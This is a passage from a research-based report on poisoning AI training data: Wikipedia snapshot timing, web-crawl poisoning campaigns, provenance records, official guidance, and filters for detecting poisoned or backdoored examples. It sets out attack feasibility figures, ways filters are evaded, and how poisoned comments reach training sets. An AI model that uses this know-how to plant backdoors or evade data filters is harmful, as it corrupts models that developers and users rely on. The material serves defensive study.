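An article copied nine hours into the last run would be due about nine hours into the next. Most of these predictions were right to within about half an hour. The researchers allowed another half-hour for uncertainty about the true copying times, and so assumed that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copy. About 32% of the reverts in their data came more than an hour after the edit.

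From these figures they calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that blocked accounts and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below that. On the other hand, they assumed only one attempt per article. Of the 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%.

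Copying the articles in random order would stop an attacker from predicting when each one will be copied. A malicious edit would then have to survive for up to a full day. Moderators took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so spreading the copying randomly over 24 hours would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles. This assumes that the attacker doesn't restore the edit from new accounts.

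Holding each encyclopaedia snapshot for a day before release would give moderators time to correct it. Half of all reverts happened within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would reduce the vandalism that gets through from 50% to 10%. Only trusted moderators would be allowed to make changes during that day, since an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete good material. The delay has little downside, because a day-old snapshot is nearly as useful for training as a fresh one.

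Both defences rely on someone noticing that the edit is bad. An attacker can choose articles that few people watch, or make changes that look correct to a human reader.

### When there is no trusted original

Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages used to train many language models, is harder to protect. Nobody vetted the pages before the archive copied them, so there is no approved version to compare a hash with and no moderators to wait for.

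Carlini and colleagues suggest looking for consensus instead, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites. But the rule would also exclude anything that only one site has published, including most original writing and photography.

A less drastic option is to limit how much any one source may contribute. Suppose a developer accepts at most ten pages from each domain. An attacker who wants to place 250 documents, as in the earlier backdoor experiments, then needs 25 domains instead of one, which takes more work but doesn't cost much more. The same limit would discard nearly all of Wikipedia, so the developer would have to set higher limits for trusted sources. On a large platform, the domain reveals little about who wrote a page, so a limit for each account would be more useful.

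It is also hard to count sources correctly. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics laboratory, found articles from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, in Common Crawl (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). The archive held 37 of the network's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 in English a year later. A limit on the data taken from each domain would have slowed this growth only if the developer had recognised the network's many sites as a single source. DFRLab expects the articles to skew language models' answers on topics that matter to Russian foreign policy, but the archive figures don't measure that effect.

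### Records inside the developer's own pipeline

After the download, people or programs can alter the data during storage, filtering and labelling. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written by six security agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand, describes how to track such changes.

The basic tool is a signed manifest, a file that lists every item in a dataset with its source, collection date and hash. The maintainer signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it is the list the maintainer signed. They can then compare the stored files with the list to find any that someone has altered, removed or added.

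Versioned storage keeps the old copy whenever an item changes. The agencies recommend a database that only allows additions, where each change, even a permanent crop or resize of an image, is a new entry signed by the person who made it. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, they stop the run and audit the data. This uses more storage, and the agencies acknowledge that it conflicts with the need to delete outdated material.

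Content credentials do a similar job for individual media files. They are signed metadata that travel with a file and record who made it and how they edited it. A data bill of materials covers a whole model. It lists the datasets and versions used to train the model, including those behind any ready-made model the developer started from.

| Measure | What it would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
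| Signed manifest | Changes to the data after signing | Poison that was present at signing |
| Versioned, append-only storage | Silent changes by an insider, and changes nobody can undo | Poison in the first version |
| Access control | Edits by people without permission | Poison from authorised staff, crowd workers or users |
| Content credentials | Altered copies presented as a known creator's work | Files without credentials, and poison signed by its own maker |
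| Data bill of materials | Use of a dataset or model already known to be bad | Any source that nobody has found out about yet |
| Limit for each source | One site or account supplying all the poison | An attacker with many sites or accounts |

In language-model training, access control does not keep out an attacker who joins the people allowed to contribute. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers deliberately gather fine-tuning data and human feedback from large numbers of people.

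A valid signature also doesn't protect customers from a dishonest maintainer, who could sign a clean list for one customer and a poisoned list for another. Carlini and colleagues propose public logs for datasets, like those that record websites' security certificates. Every customer could then check that they had received the same list as everyone else.

Domain names are a weak form of identity in all these records. If a newspaper closes and an attacker buys its domain, a record that lists only the domain will make the attacker's pages look as trustworthy as the newspaper's. The collection date and the hash allow a developer to tell them apart.

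### What official guidance and law require

*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, announced the agencies' guidance on 22 May 2025. CISA encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, which is at version 1.0 and creates no legal duty. ExecutiveGov still cites it as the government's advice on the subject in a preview of a defence conference planned for February 2027.

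The guidance adopts the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed, including hashes checked at download and random or delayed snapshots. It tells organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until a better system of trust exists. It also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free from known compromised data. Such a certificate gives limited assurance, because a supplier that never looked for poison could honestly say it knew of none.

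One of the agencies' recommendations is to add clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. Five months later, the experiments with 250 documents showed that this fails against simple backdoors in language models.

The voluntary guidance in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues recommends publishing hashes, controlling access and keeping records of provenance. It also suggests that developers treat models as untrusted components, so that a poisoned one can do less damage. The March 2025 edition is final, though Vassilev and colleagues replaced the file with a corrected version that April.

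European law goes further, but doesn't yet apply to these systems. The EU AI Act's *Article 15* will require high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I. The text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, mentions data poisoning by name and requires "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" on training data, but only "where appropriate". The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds, in a non-binding summary, that the technical solutions should suit each system's risks and context. A developer therefore has to decide whether hashes or signed manifests are enough.

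*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, which covers general-purpose models.

### Poison that its suppliers openly offer

Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (January 2026) reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to link to pages of wrong or harmful information prepared to poison AI models. Crawlers that gather training data follow the links and collect the pages. According to Red Hot Cyber, the campaign's founders work in AI development.

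In their statement of purpose, quoted in the Hacker News discussion *Poison Fountain*, they begin by agreeing with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and one commenter sums up the site's message as "AI is a threat, and here is how we push back". AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026), a brief April digest, instead describes the campaign's online community as website owners retaliating against crawlers that ignore their instructions and overload small sites. The pages reportedly contain code that looks right but has subtle errors, and the community wants to supply a terabyte of it a day by the end of 2026.

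None of these accounts includes a measurement of the campaign's effect on a model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that AI companies' filtering makes commercial models considerably harder to poison, but also gives no figures. The terabyte is a target for what crawlers download, which could include the same pages many times. How much of it ends up in a training set is unknown.

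Scattered mistakes in code would mainly lower a model's general quality, and clean data can dilute that effect. A few hundred pages that all contained the same planted trigger would be more dangerous.

Provenance records would do little to keep this material out. A poisoned page hasn't changed since its owner published it, so its hash matches, and the owner could truthfully sign it. Volunteers on many separate sites can each stay below a per-source limit, and if they publish the same text, it may also pass a consensus test. A developer could block the addresses of poisoned pages, but only after identifying them.

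### Tracing a bad source later

The same records become much more useful once a developer has found some poisoned examples. In the earlier example, a search finds only 750 of an attacker's 1,000 documents. If the records show that all 750 came from four domains, the developer can remove everything from those domains, probably including many of the 250 documents that the search missed. This also removes any genuine material from those domains.

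If the first sign of trouble is a model that misbehaves, the developer does not yet know which training examples were poisoned. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique, poison forensics, that traces the misbehaviour back to the examples that caused it. Provenance records can then link those examples to a supplier, and the developer can check what else that supplier contributed.

Source records can do this only if each example stays linked to its source through every stage of processing. Removing duplicates can break the link. When the same text appears on two sites, the program usually keeps one copy, and if it records only one address, a later search for everything from the other site will miss the text. Combining short documents into longer training sequences causes the same problem unless the developer records which documents went into each sequence.

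## How do filters find poisoned examples before training?

Provenance records can't expose a poisoned example that its author published and signed, so a developer also has to inspect the examples. Sanitisation usually means giving each example a suspicion score, removing those with the highest scores and training the final model on the rest. The filters in this section are for data with labels or captions, and unlabelled web text needs different ones.

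Every filter relies on the assumption that poisoned examples differ measurably from clean ones. This seems reasonable because, as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, examples that closely resemble the clean data barely change the model, so an attacker has to plant something different. Filters measure different properties, and each can miss poison that differs from clean data in some other way.

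### Distance from the class centre

The simplest filter averages all the examples with a given label and scores each example by its distance from that average. In the earlier example of fitting one number, the planted 23s raised the mean of the 100 values from 3 to 4, but they are still 19 away from it, while the genuine 3s are only 1 away. Removing the furthest 5% therefore removes all the poison and nothing else.

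This method suits tables of numbers, such as the word counts of emails, but it treats all columns as equally important. Koh and colleagues also describe a version that measures distance only along the line joining the centres of two classes, because differences in that direction affect a classifier most.

The method works less well on photographs, because the average of a thousand cat pictures is a blur and ordinary variation between cats is much larger than the changes an attacker makes. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) picked the 100 images closest to the average of an attacked class and counted how many were clean. When feature collision had poisoned a tenth of the class, 90 were clean, as expected from a random choice. With a BadNets backdoor in a third of the class, 63 were clean, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

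### Disagreement with neighbours

A filter can also compare an example with the ones most similar to it. Deep k-NN uses a neural network to compute each image's features, then flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among the k images with the closest features.

Comparing each picture's label with the labels of its k nearest neighbours can expose the feature-collision attack described earlier. The altered cat pictures have mostly dogs as neighbours, so the label "cat" stands out. But k has to be large, because a poisoned picture's closest neighbours may be other poisoned pictures with the same label.

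Han, Atefi and colleagues (*SAGE*, 2026) tested Deep k-NN on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images and three clean-label attacks. On average, it found between 19 and 219 of the poisoned images, depending on the attack and how much the attacker had changed the pixels, but the attack success rate still fell from as much as 100% to 20% or less in every setting. Some attacks evidently need most of their poisoned examples to work together, unlike the language-model backdoors that needed only 250 documents.

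### Attackers who plan for the filter

Koh and colleagues tested five filters against an attacker who expects them. The first two were the two versions of the class-centre filter, and the third removed examples far from their nearest neighbours. The fourth trained a model on the uncleaned data and removed the examples that model fitted worst. The fifth removed examples that varied in unusual directions.

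Despite the filters, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% for a spam classifier trained on emails from the company Enron, and from 12% to 29% for a classifier of film reviews. Older attacks, designed without filters in mind, all failed against the same defences, so testing a filter only on those attacks would have made it look far more effective than it was.

Some data was harder to attack. The error in telling dogs from fish rose from 1% to 8%, and the error in telling handwritten 1s from 7s hardly changed. Earlier work had proved a limit on the damage for the digits, which is the kind of guarantee that certified methods give.

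The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the developer's training procedure, among other advantages. The models were simple linear classifiers, so the exact figures don't apply to neural networks. The weakness probably does apply, because anomaly detectors work best on faults that arise independently, and an attacker can coordinate all the poisoned examples.

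Koh and colleagues also warn against relying on regularisation instead. Raising λ can make these attacks more damaging, because a heavily penalised model can't fit the few poisoned examples, so they keep influencing its weights. In the earlier experiments where a higher λ helped, the developer chose it using a trusted set.

### Clusters in a network's representations

An attacker might label a photo of a stop sign with a sticker on it as "speed limit". A network trained on this photo and on real speed-limit signs can learn to give them the same label for different reasons, so its internal features for them tend to differ. To detect this difference with activation clustering, the developer trains a network on the suspect data, takes the features from its last layer, splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller group.

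*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on 85,511 one-second recordings. Ten of the twelve classes are command words such as "left" and "stop", one is silence and background noise, and one contains other words. The attacker added a quiet clap to about 5,400 recordings of other words and labelled them "left". A model trained on this data then classified 99.75% of other words with a clap as "left".

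Activation clustering removed only 4% of the poisoned recordings, probably because they outnumbered the 3,577 genuine recordings of "left" in the data. Thebaud and colleagues likewise suspect the high share of poison, and also the low volume of the clap.

Their own defence uses the labels only after clustering. A network first learns features from the sounds alone, by learning to produce similar outputs for differently altered copies of the same recording. The developer then groups the recordings into 1,000 clusters by their features and keeps only those whose label is the most common one in their cluster. A recording of "house" with a quiet clap and the label "left" still sounds like "house", so it joins other recordings of that word and is removed because "left" is a minority label there. In a second round, the developer uses the remaining labels to find features that separate the classes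 better, and clusters everything again.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Accuracy | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.75% | 86.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Activation clustering | 99.26% | 85.3% | 4.2% | 24.4% |
| Spectral signatures (described below) | 99.51% | 70.8% | 70.3% | 43.3% |
| Clusters learned without labels | 1.72% | 93.6% | 99.6% | 7.4% |
| The same, with a second round | 0.25% | 91.4% | 99.7% | 5.5% |
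| A perfect filter | 0.25% | 94.9% | 100% | 0% |

The accuracy figures come from a test set in which one of twelve classes contains the clap. In the third row, removing 70% of the poisoned recordings left about 1,600, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

The defence was less reliable when the attack changed. With "on" as the target word instead of "left", 7.6% of triggered recordings still fooled the classifier. Thebaud and colleagues also tried removing recordings only from the class that seemed most likely to be under attack, which kept nearly all the clean data. But when the attacker poisoned recordings of "no", a much smaller class, this method selected the wrong class and the backdoor succeeded 97.5% of the time. The approach also depends on poisoned examples being mislabelled, and in a clean-label attack their labels would match the rest of their cluster.

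### Spectral signatures

Splitting a class into two groups works poorly when the poisoned group is small or overlaps with the clean one. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, instead look for the single direction in which the features of a class vary most. If the poisoned examples share a strong feature that the others lack, they stretch the class in that direction. The algorithm runs as follows:

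1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each of the n examples in one class, record its representation rᵢ, the list of features that a late layer of the network computes.
3. Subtract the class average r̄ from each representation, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
4. Find the top right singular vector v of M. This is the direction, of length 1, that makes the sum of the squared projections as large as possible.
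5. Give each example the score sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the developer expects in the class.
7. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

Suppose that a class has ten images and the network computes two features for each. Eight images are clean and two are poisoned:

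| Images | Features | After subtracting the average (10, 10) | Projection on v = (0.6, 0.8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clean | (3, 9) | (−7, −1) | −5 | 25 |
| 4 clean | (11, 3) | (1, −7) | −5 | 25 |
| 1 poisoned | (18, 29) | (8, 19) | 20 | 400 |
| 1 poisoned | (26, 23) | (16, 13) | 20 | 400 |

The squared projections add up to 8 × 25 + 2 × 400 = 1,000 along v and only 250 at right angles to it, so v is the top direction. A developer who expects at most two poisoned images removes three images, in this case both poisoned ones and one clean one.

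Distance from the centre would also have worked with two features, but a real network computes many more, and distance adds up the harmless variation in all of them. Tran and colleagues found that the lengths of clean and poisoned representations overlapped substantially, while their projections on v separated them clearly. The method did not work on raw pixels, because the trigger stands out only after a network has learned to rely on it.

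They also prove a condition under which the filter must work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the clean group and of the poisoned group in any direction. The filter can separate the groups almost completely if the distance d between their averages satisfies

d² ≥ 6σ² / ε

To meet the condition, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart at ε = 10% and about 24.5σ apart at 1%, so rarer poison has to stand out much more. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The filter works in the small example even though d² is 625, below the 750 that the condition requires.

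On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to a class of 5,000. The filter removed every poisoned image in 9 of 16 tests, and after retraining the backdoor's success rate was at most one percentage point higher than on a clean network. In the worst case, 57 poisoned images remained. The backdoor in that test was also the weakest, succeeding only 74% of the time before filtering, so it presumably left a fainter trace.

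Poisoned examples with correct labels can be very hard to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) uses poisoned images that are correctly labelled and not visibly marked. The researchers ran a spectral filter on the class they had poisoned, which had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and let it flag 135. The filter found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and about half of them for one pair.

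Activation clustering and spectral signatures both start by training a model on the suspect data, so they filter the data after a first training run but before the final one. The speech defence also trains a model first, although that network doesn't use labels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral method to models of program code and starts in the same way. The developer has to pay for the extra run and must not release the first model, which probably contains the backdoor. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, the extra run took about 90 minutes on one graphics card. For a large language model, it could nearly double the cost of pretraining.

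### A trigger can be an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that better measurements won't completely solve the problem. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, without changing the labels. A network trained on the result tended to classify other things as cats when they wore a hat. The hats were a backdoor trigger, but an honest photographer whose cats happened to wear hats could have supplied much the same pictures.

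If an honest photographer and an attacker submit identical datasets, a filter that sees only the data must treat them the same way, so it either removes the photographer's pictures or keeps the attacker's. The spam filter in the earlier example likewise had no way to determine whether newsletters were wanted. In other settings, theorists avoid this problem by assuming that clean data follow a known pattern, such as a bell curve, but nobody has an adequate description of clean photographs.

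Some triggers exist without any attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to label a picture "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports similar weaknesses in image and text models downloaded from public collections, with no sign that anyone had poisoned them. A filter that removed every picture with such a feature would also delete many clean pictures of deer.

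Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a filter has to assume something about the clean data or about the attack, and that an attacker can try to violate the assumption:

| What the filter assumes | What can violate it |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have different representations | An attack that makes the representations overlap |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | A realistic object, such as a hat |
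| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean data | Clean-label poison, which still teaches the model about its class |

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" proposes finding poisoned examples by assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it greatly changes the model's answers on other examples that contain it. An attacker can't easily get around this assumption by planting a weaker trigger, because the backdoor would be weaker too. And if some natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger.

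To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 networks for each experiment, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and recorded how the networks' answers depended on which examples were present. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforced one another. In eight tests, backdoors had lowered accuracy on triggered images to between 11% and 76%. Removing the most suspicious tenth of the data, or a fifth in one test, restored that accuracy to 83–85%. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 87% to 83–85%.

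The assumption initially failed in one test, where 5% of the data was poisoned. A random half of the dataset already contained so much poison that another poisoned example made no difference, so the trigger seemed to have no strength. Training on 30% of the data instead of half corrected this. A rival filter based on the third assumption in the table did slightly better in six of the eight tests, but left accuracy on triggered images at 71% in another. The method uses 100,000 training runs per dataset, so it is more useful for understanding backdoors than for everyday filtering.

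### Image-text pairs

In *TraceGuard* (September 2026), Li, Xiao and colleagues start from a similar idea but avoid the training runs. They argue that a filter should look for whatever makes an attack effective. A small number of poisoned examples can change a large model only if they push it in the same direction, so they must share some pattern. An attacker can make each picture and caption look plausible, but can't remove the shared pattern without weakening the attack.

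Suppose an attacker wants a model to describe dogs as trucks and collects varied photographs of dogs with captions about a red truck. TraceGuard converts each picture and each caption into a list of numbers with ready-made networks, so that similar items get similar lists. It then computes six measurements:

- **Support from picture neighbours:** how similar a caption is to the captions of the most similar pictures. Other dog pictures have captions about dogs, so support is low.
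- **Support from caption neighbours:** how similar a picture is to the pictures whose captions are most similar.
- **Neighbour disagreement:** whether moving to a similar picture and then to a similar caption leads to different examples than moving in the opposite order.
- **Support gap:** how much less similar an example's neighbours are in the other medium than in the one used to find them.
- **Phrase frequency:** how often the most common phrase in the caption appears in the whole dataset.
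- **Erasure gain:** how much support from picture neighbours rises after deleting one phrase. Deleting "red truck" would make the caption fit better.

Each measurement can be extreme for harmless reasons, since many clean captions repeat common phrases. TraceGuard therefore combines the measurements into five rankings and counts how many place each example near the top. It decides how much data to remove based on where this agreement drops, then refines the selection using phrases that the suspicious examples share. The developer doesn't need to know the contamination rate, α.

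Li and colleagues tested the filter on 19 combinations of attack and task. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19 combinations, the measure of attack success was at most 1% after training on the filtered data.

At these average rates, if a dataset of a million pairs contained 1,000 poisoned ones, the filter would leave 16 of them and discard about 54,000 clean pairs. Sixteen may be too few for many attacks, but if an attacker planted 50,000, about 800 would remain. Li and colleagues also report that attackers who fully knew the method could evade it in some tests, and that it removes clean data even when a dataset contains no poison.

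### What a trusted set changes

A trusted set weakens the argument about hats, because the filter no longer receives the same information in both cases. Trusted photographs of dogs and people in hats would show that a hat doesn't make something a cat. A trusted set can also show how common a feature should be. For example, hats might appear on 1% of the cats in the suspect data but on none of 300 trusted cats. If 1% were the rate in clean data, a sample of 300 would contain no hats only about 5% of the time, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

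But someone first has to think of checking hats. A developer who tests thousands of features at that level will get many false alarms. If the trigger is absent from the trusted set, comparing against that set can show that the feature is unusual but not that it is malicious.

The trusted set must also be clean, and small mistakes in it can be costly. Zeng and colleagues took five defences that rely on such a set and deliberately added poison to it. Three of their results were:

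| Defence | Poison added to the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with the added poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector, which looks for poisoned images | 1 in 100 | Detects 99.95% of poison | Detects 3.11% |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors from a trained model | 8 in 1,000 | Attack success 12.6% | Attack success 81.8% |
| MW-Net, which gives suspect examples less weight | 20 in 100 | Accuracy 91.2% | Accuracy 81.8% |

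Zeng and colleagues summarise these tests as showing that less than 1% poison is enough to break the defences. However, only the I-BAU test used less than 1%, and the MW-Net test used 20%. Even 1% matters in practice, because a developer who picks 100 images at random from a dataset with α = 1% has a 63% chance of getting at least one poisoned image.

### Can people find the poison by looking?

Professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned examples that had altered images but correct labels, in a test that Han and colleagues cite as evidence against relying on human checks. The test comes from the same paper by Zeng and colleagues, who built 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 100 images in each, using a different attack for each dataset. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies, gave each dataset to three of them, and asked whether each image was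 clean and matched its label.

| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Images and labels | 10 | 10.8% |
| Images only | 5 | Over 86% |

The 86% figure comes from five of the 16 attacks and 15 of the 48 inspectors. Inspectors also flagged about 9% of the clean images, so on clean-label attacks they did little better than someone flagging a tenth of the images at random. When the attacker had changed the labels, inspectors did much better than the automated methods.

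CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels across. People may notice more in larger photographs, but Zeng and colleagues do not settle whether they do. For now, the study supports using people to find wrong labels, but not to certify that images are free from small changes.

### Using a few confirmed poisoned examples

Most defences that use verified data use only clean examples. SAGE, which Han and colleagues presented in October 2026, also uses examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. A filter that has only clean examples to show what normal data look like must treat anything unusual as suspect. Adding confirmed poisoned examples shows which kind of unusual example to look for.

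In the main experiments the verified set had just 22 images: two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and two poisoned ones. Han and colleagues trained a network on a different collection, CIFAR-100, to place similar images close together. For each unverified image i, they then computed an estimated probability of poison,

pᵢ = Σⱼ exp(c · simᵢⱼ) · gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(c · simᵢⱼ)

The sums run over the 22 verified images. The similarity simᵢⱼ lies between −1 and 1, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and c controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes every image with pᵢ of at least 0.5. If c is 13, close to one of the reported values, two poisoned images outweigh 20 clean ones that share the same similarity score once the poisoned images' scores are about 0.18 higher.

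The filter itself fits no weights to the 22 images, which are far too few to train a classifier. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) instead train a detector on large numbers of images poisoned by known attacks, and add another detector for each new attack.

Han and colleagues poisoned 500 of 50,000 images (α = 1%) and repeated each test on 20 datasets. Each attack aimed to make the classifier mislabel one chosen photograph. EPIC, one of the filters in the comparison, discards examples during training if their effect on the weights is unlike that of other examples. The table gives attack success rates, with the average number of images removed in brackets, for pixel changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255:

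| Attack | No filter | SAGE | Deep k-NN | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 25% | 0% (769) | 10% (273) | 0% (9,190) |
| Bullseye polytope | 100% | 0% (832) | 0% (363) | 15% (9,237) |
| Gradient matching | 95% | 5% (897) | 10% (225) | 5% (20,174) |

SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in each of these cases. With 20 datasets, a rate of 5% is a single success, so the small differences between filters may be due to chance. The filters differed much more in how much data they discarded.

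Under gradient matching, accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 89.9%. This drop may have little to do with the images SAGE removed, because accuracy fell just as far with Deep k-NN, which removed only 225 images.

SAGE did less well against clean-label backdoors. It cut the success rate of the Narcissus attack from 91.2% to 13.1%, but three other backdoors still worked on 27% to 46% of triggered images. Another filter, FLARE, kept the success rates of those three at about 10% or lower, but the resulting classifiers were only 46% to 55% accurate on clean images.

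The researchers did not test an attacker who expects SAGE. Such an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, so that two confirmed examples would be less useful for finding the rest, though this might also weaken the attack. They also did not test what happens if an expert wrongly certifies a poisoned image as clean. SAGE compares images using a network trained on ordinary photographs, so medical scans or audio would need separate tests.

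Finding the first two poisoned examples may be the hardest part. At α = 1%, a developer has to examine about 200 random images on average to come across two poisoned ones. If inspectors recognise fewer than 14% of poisoned images, as in the human study, they need to examine more than 1,400 images, and an expert then has to separate the poisoned images from about 130 false alarms. A developer who has already traced a model's misbehaviour to some of its training examples can skip this search.

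## Can a web-scale text corpus be filtered well enough?

Web text is much harder to search by hand than an image collection like CIFAR-10. If 250 documents in a corpus of 260 million are poisoned, a reader would have to check about a million documents, on average, to find one. The text also has no labels or captions that a program could compare with the content. Developers throw away most of the web text they collect before training, which removes some of the poison by accident.

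### What ordinary cleaning removes

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes the usual filtering steps. A program first extracts the main text of each page, dropping menus, lists of links and other clutter, along with any poison an attacker put in them. A language filter then keeps the pages that are probably in the right language, which may exclude documents made up largely of random characters.

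Quality filters come next. Some are simple rules about a page's length, repetition or share of symbols. Others are small classifiers trained to estimate, for example, how educational a page is. These filters may remove poison that looks like spam, but they probably won't catch false statements written in fluent prose.

Deduplication removes near-identical documents, so it works against an attacker who publishes one text at thousands of addresses, but not against one who publishes a different text at each. Zhang and colleagues found 179 archived pages from one website that feeds junk to crawlers, only 55 of which were distinct. The server for Poison Fountain, the campaign that supplies deliberately wrong text and code, generates a new page for every request, so all 14 of its archived pages were distinct.

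Many developers also remove toxic text, using a list of banned words or another classifier. This could catch poison that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, since those examples contain harmful answers, but it wouldn't catch documents that teach a model to switch to German after a trigger.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 to measure how much gets through filters. They checked 322 by hand and found false facts, broken logic or misused programming functions in 68% of them. They also applied the published cleaning rules of three web-text collections, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. The table shows the share of documents that each set of rules kept.

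| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM's rules removed 99.9% of the poison but also 99.8% of the genuine documentation. Most of the poisoned text failed a single formatting rule that technical writing often breaks. In other tests, the researchers put meaningless computer-generated text into pages with different layouts, and FineWeb's rules kept between 0% and 91.9% of it, depending on the layout.

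The filtering rules used for StarCoder2, an open model that writes programs, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from public repositories. Defects were present in 66.5% of the poisoned code before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. This test assumes that someone uploads the poisoned code to a repository where StarCoder2's developers would have looked for training code.

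Three attacks from earlier research, all known to affect models, produced poisoned examples that passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those of the clean originals.

A developer might ask a language model to check whether each document is correct. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions they gave their human checkers. The models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the humans was 0.92.

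So far, little of this material seems to have reached training sets by the routes the researchers could check. Common Crawl stored only 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed in the first half of 2026, though this count excludes any copies on sites the researchers didn't know about. They also searched part of FineWeb for pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Common Crawl had captured 36 of these pages in the period they searched, and FineWeb's rules keep about 3% of them, so about one should have got through. The researchers found one among 443 million documents. They did not train a model on any of this material.

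### Following a comment from web page to training set

The operators of Poison Fountain need website owners to cooperate. An attacker could reach many more sites by posting comments on other people's pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines this tactic. Propagandists already use automated accounts to spread messages to human readers, and they could use the same accounts to post messages meant for crawlers.

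Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that a comment aimed at a random web page ends up in a training set:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is in the extracted text) × P(page passes the filters)

The researchers estimated the first factor from 181,857 pages that Common Crawl archived in late 2025. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced genuine comments in saved copies of the pages with poisoned questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran these copies through the cleaning tools for Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

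| Step | Share that passes this step | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Deduplication made no difference. Together, the last three steps let through about 5.5% of the pages that reached them.

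If the chance of inclusion is p, an attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the training set has to try about n/p pages. For 250 documents, that is 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. This figure overestimates the work, because it counts pages with no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with a comment section would have about a 3.9% chance on each and need about 6,300 pages.

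The 6,300 comments would not necessarily create a backdoor. In the experiments where 250 documents were enough, the poisoned documents averaged roughly 1,700 tokens, whereas a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments, each surrounded by someone else's article, have the same effect.

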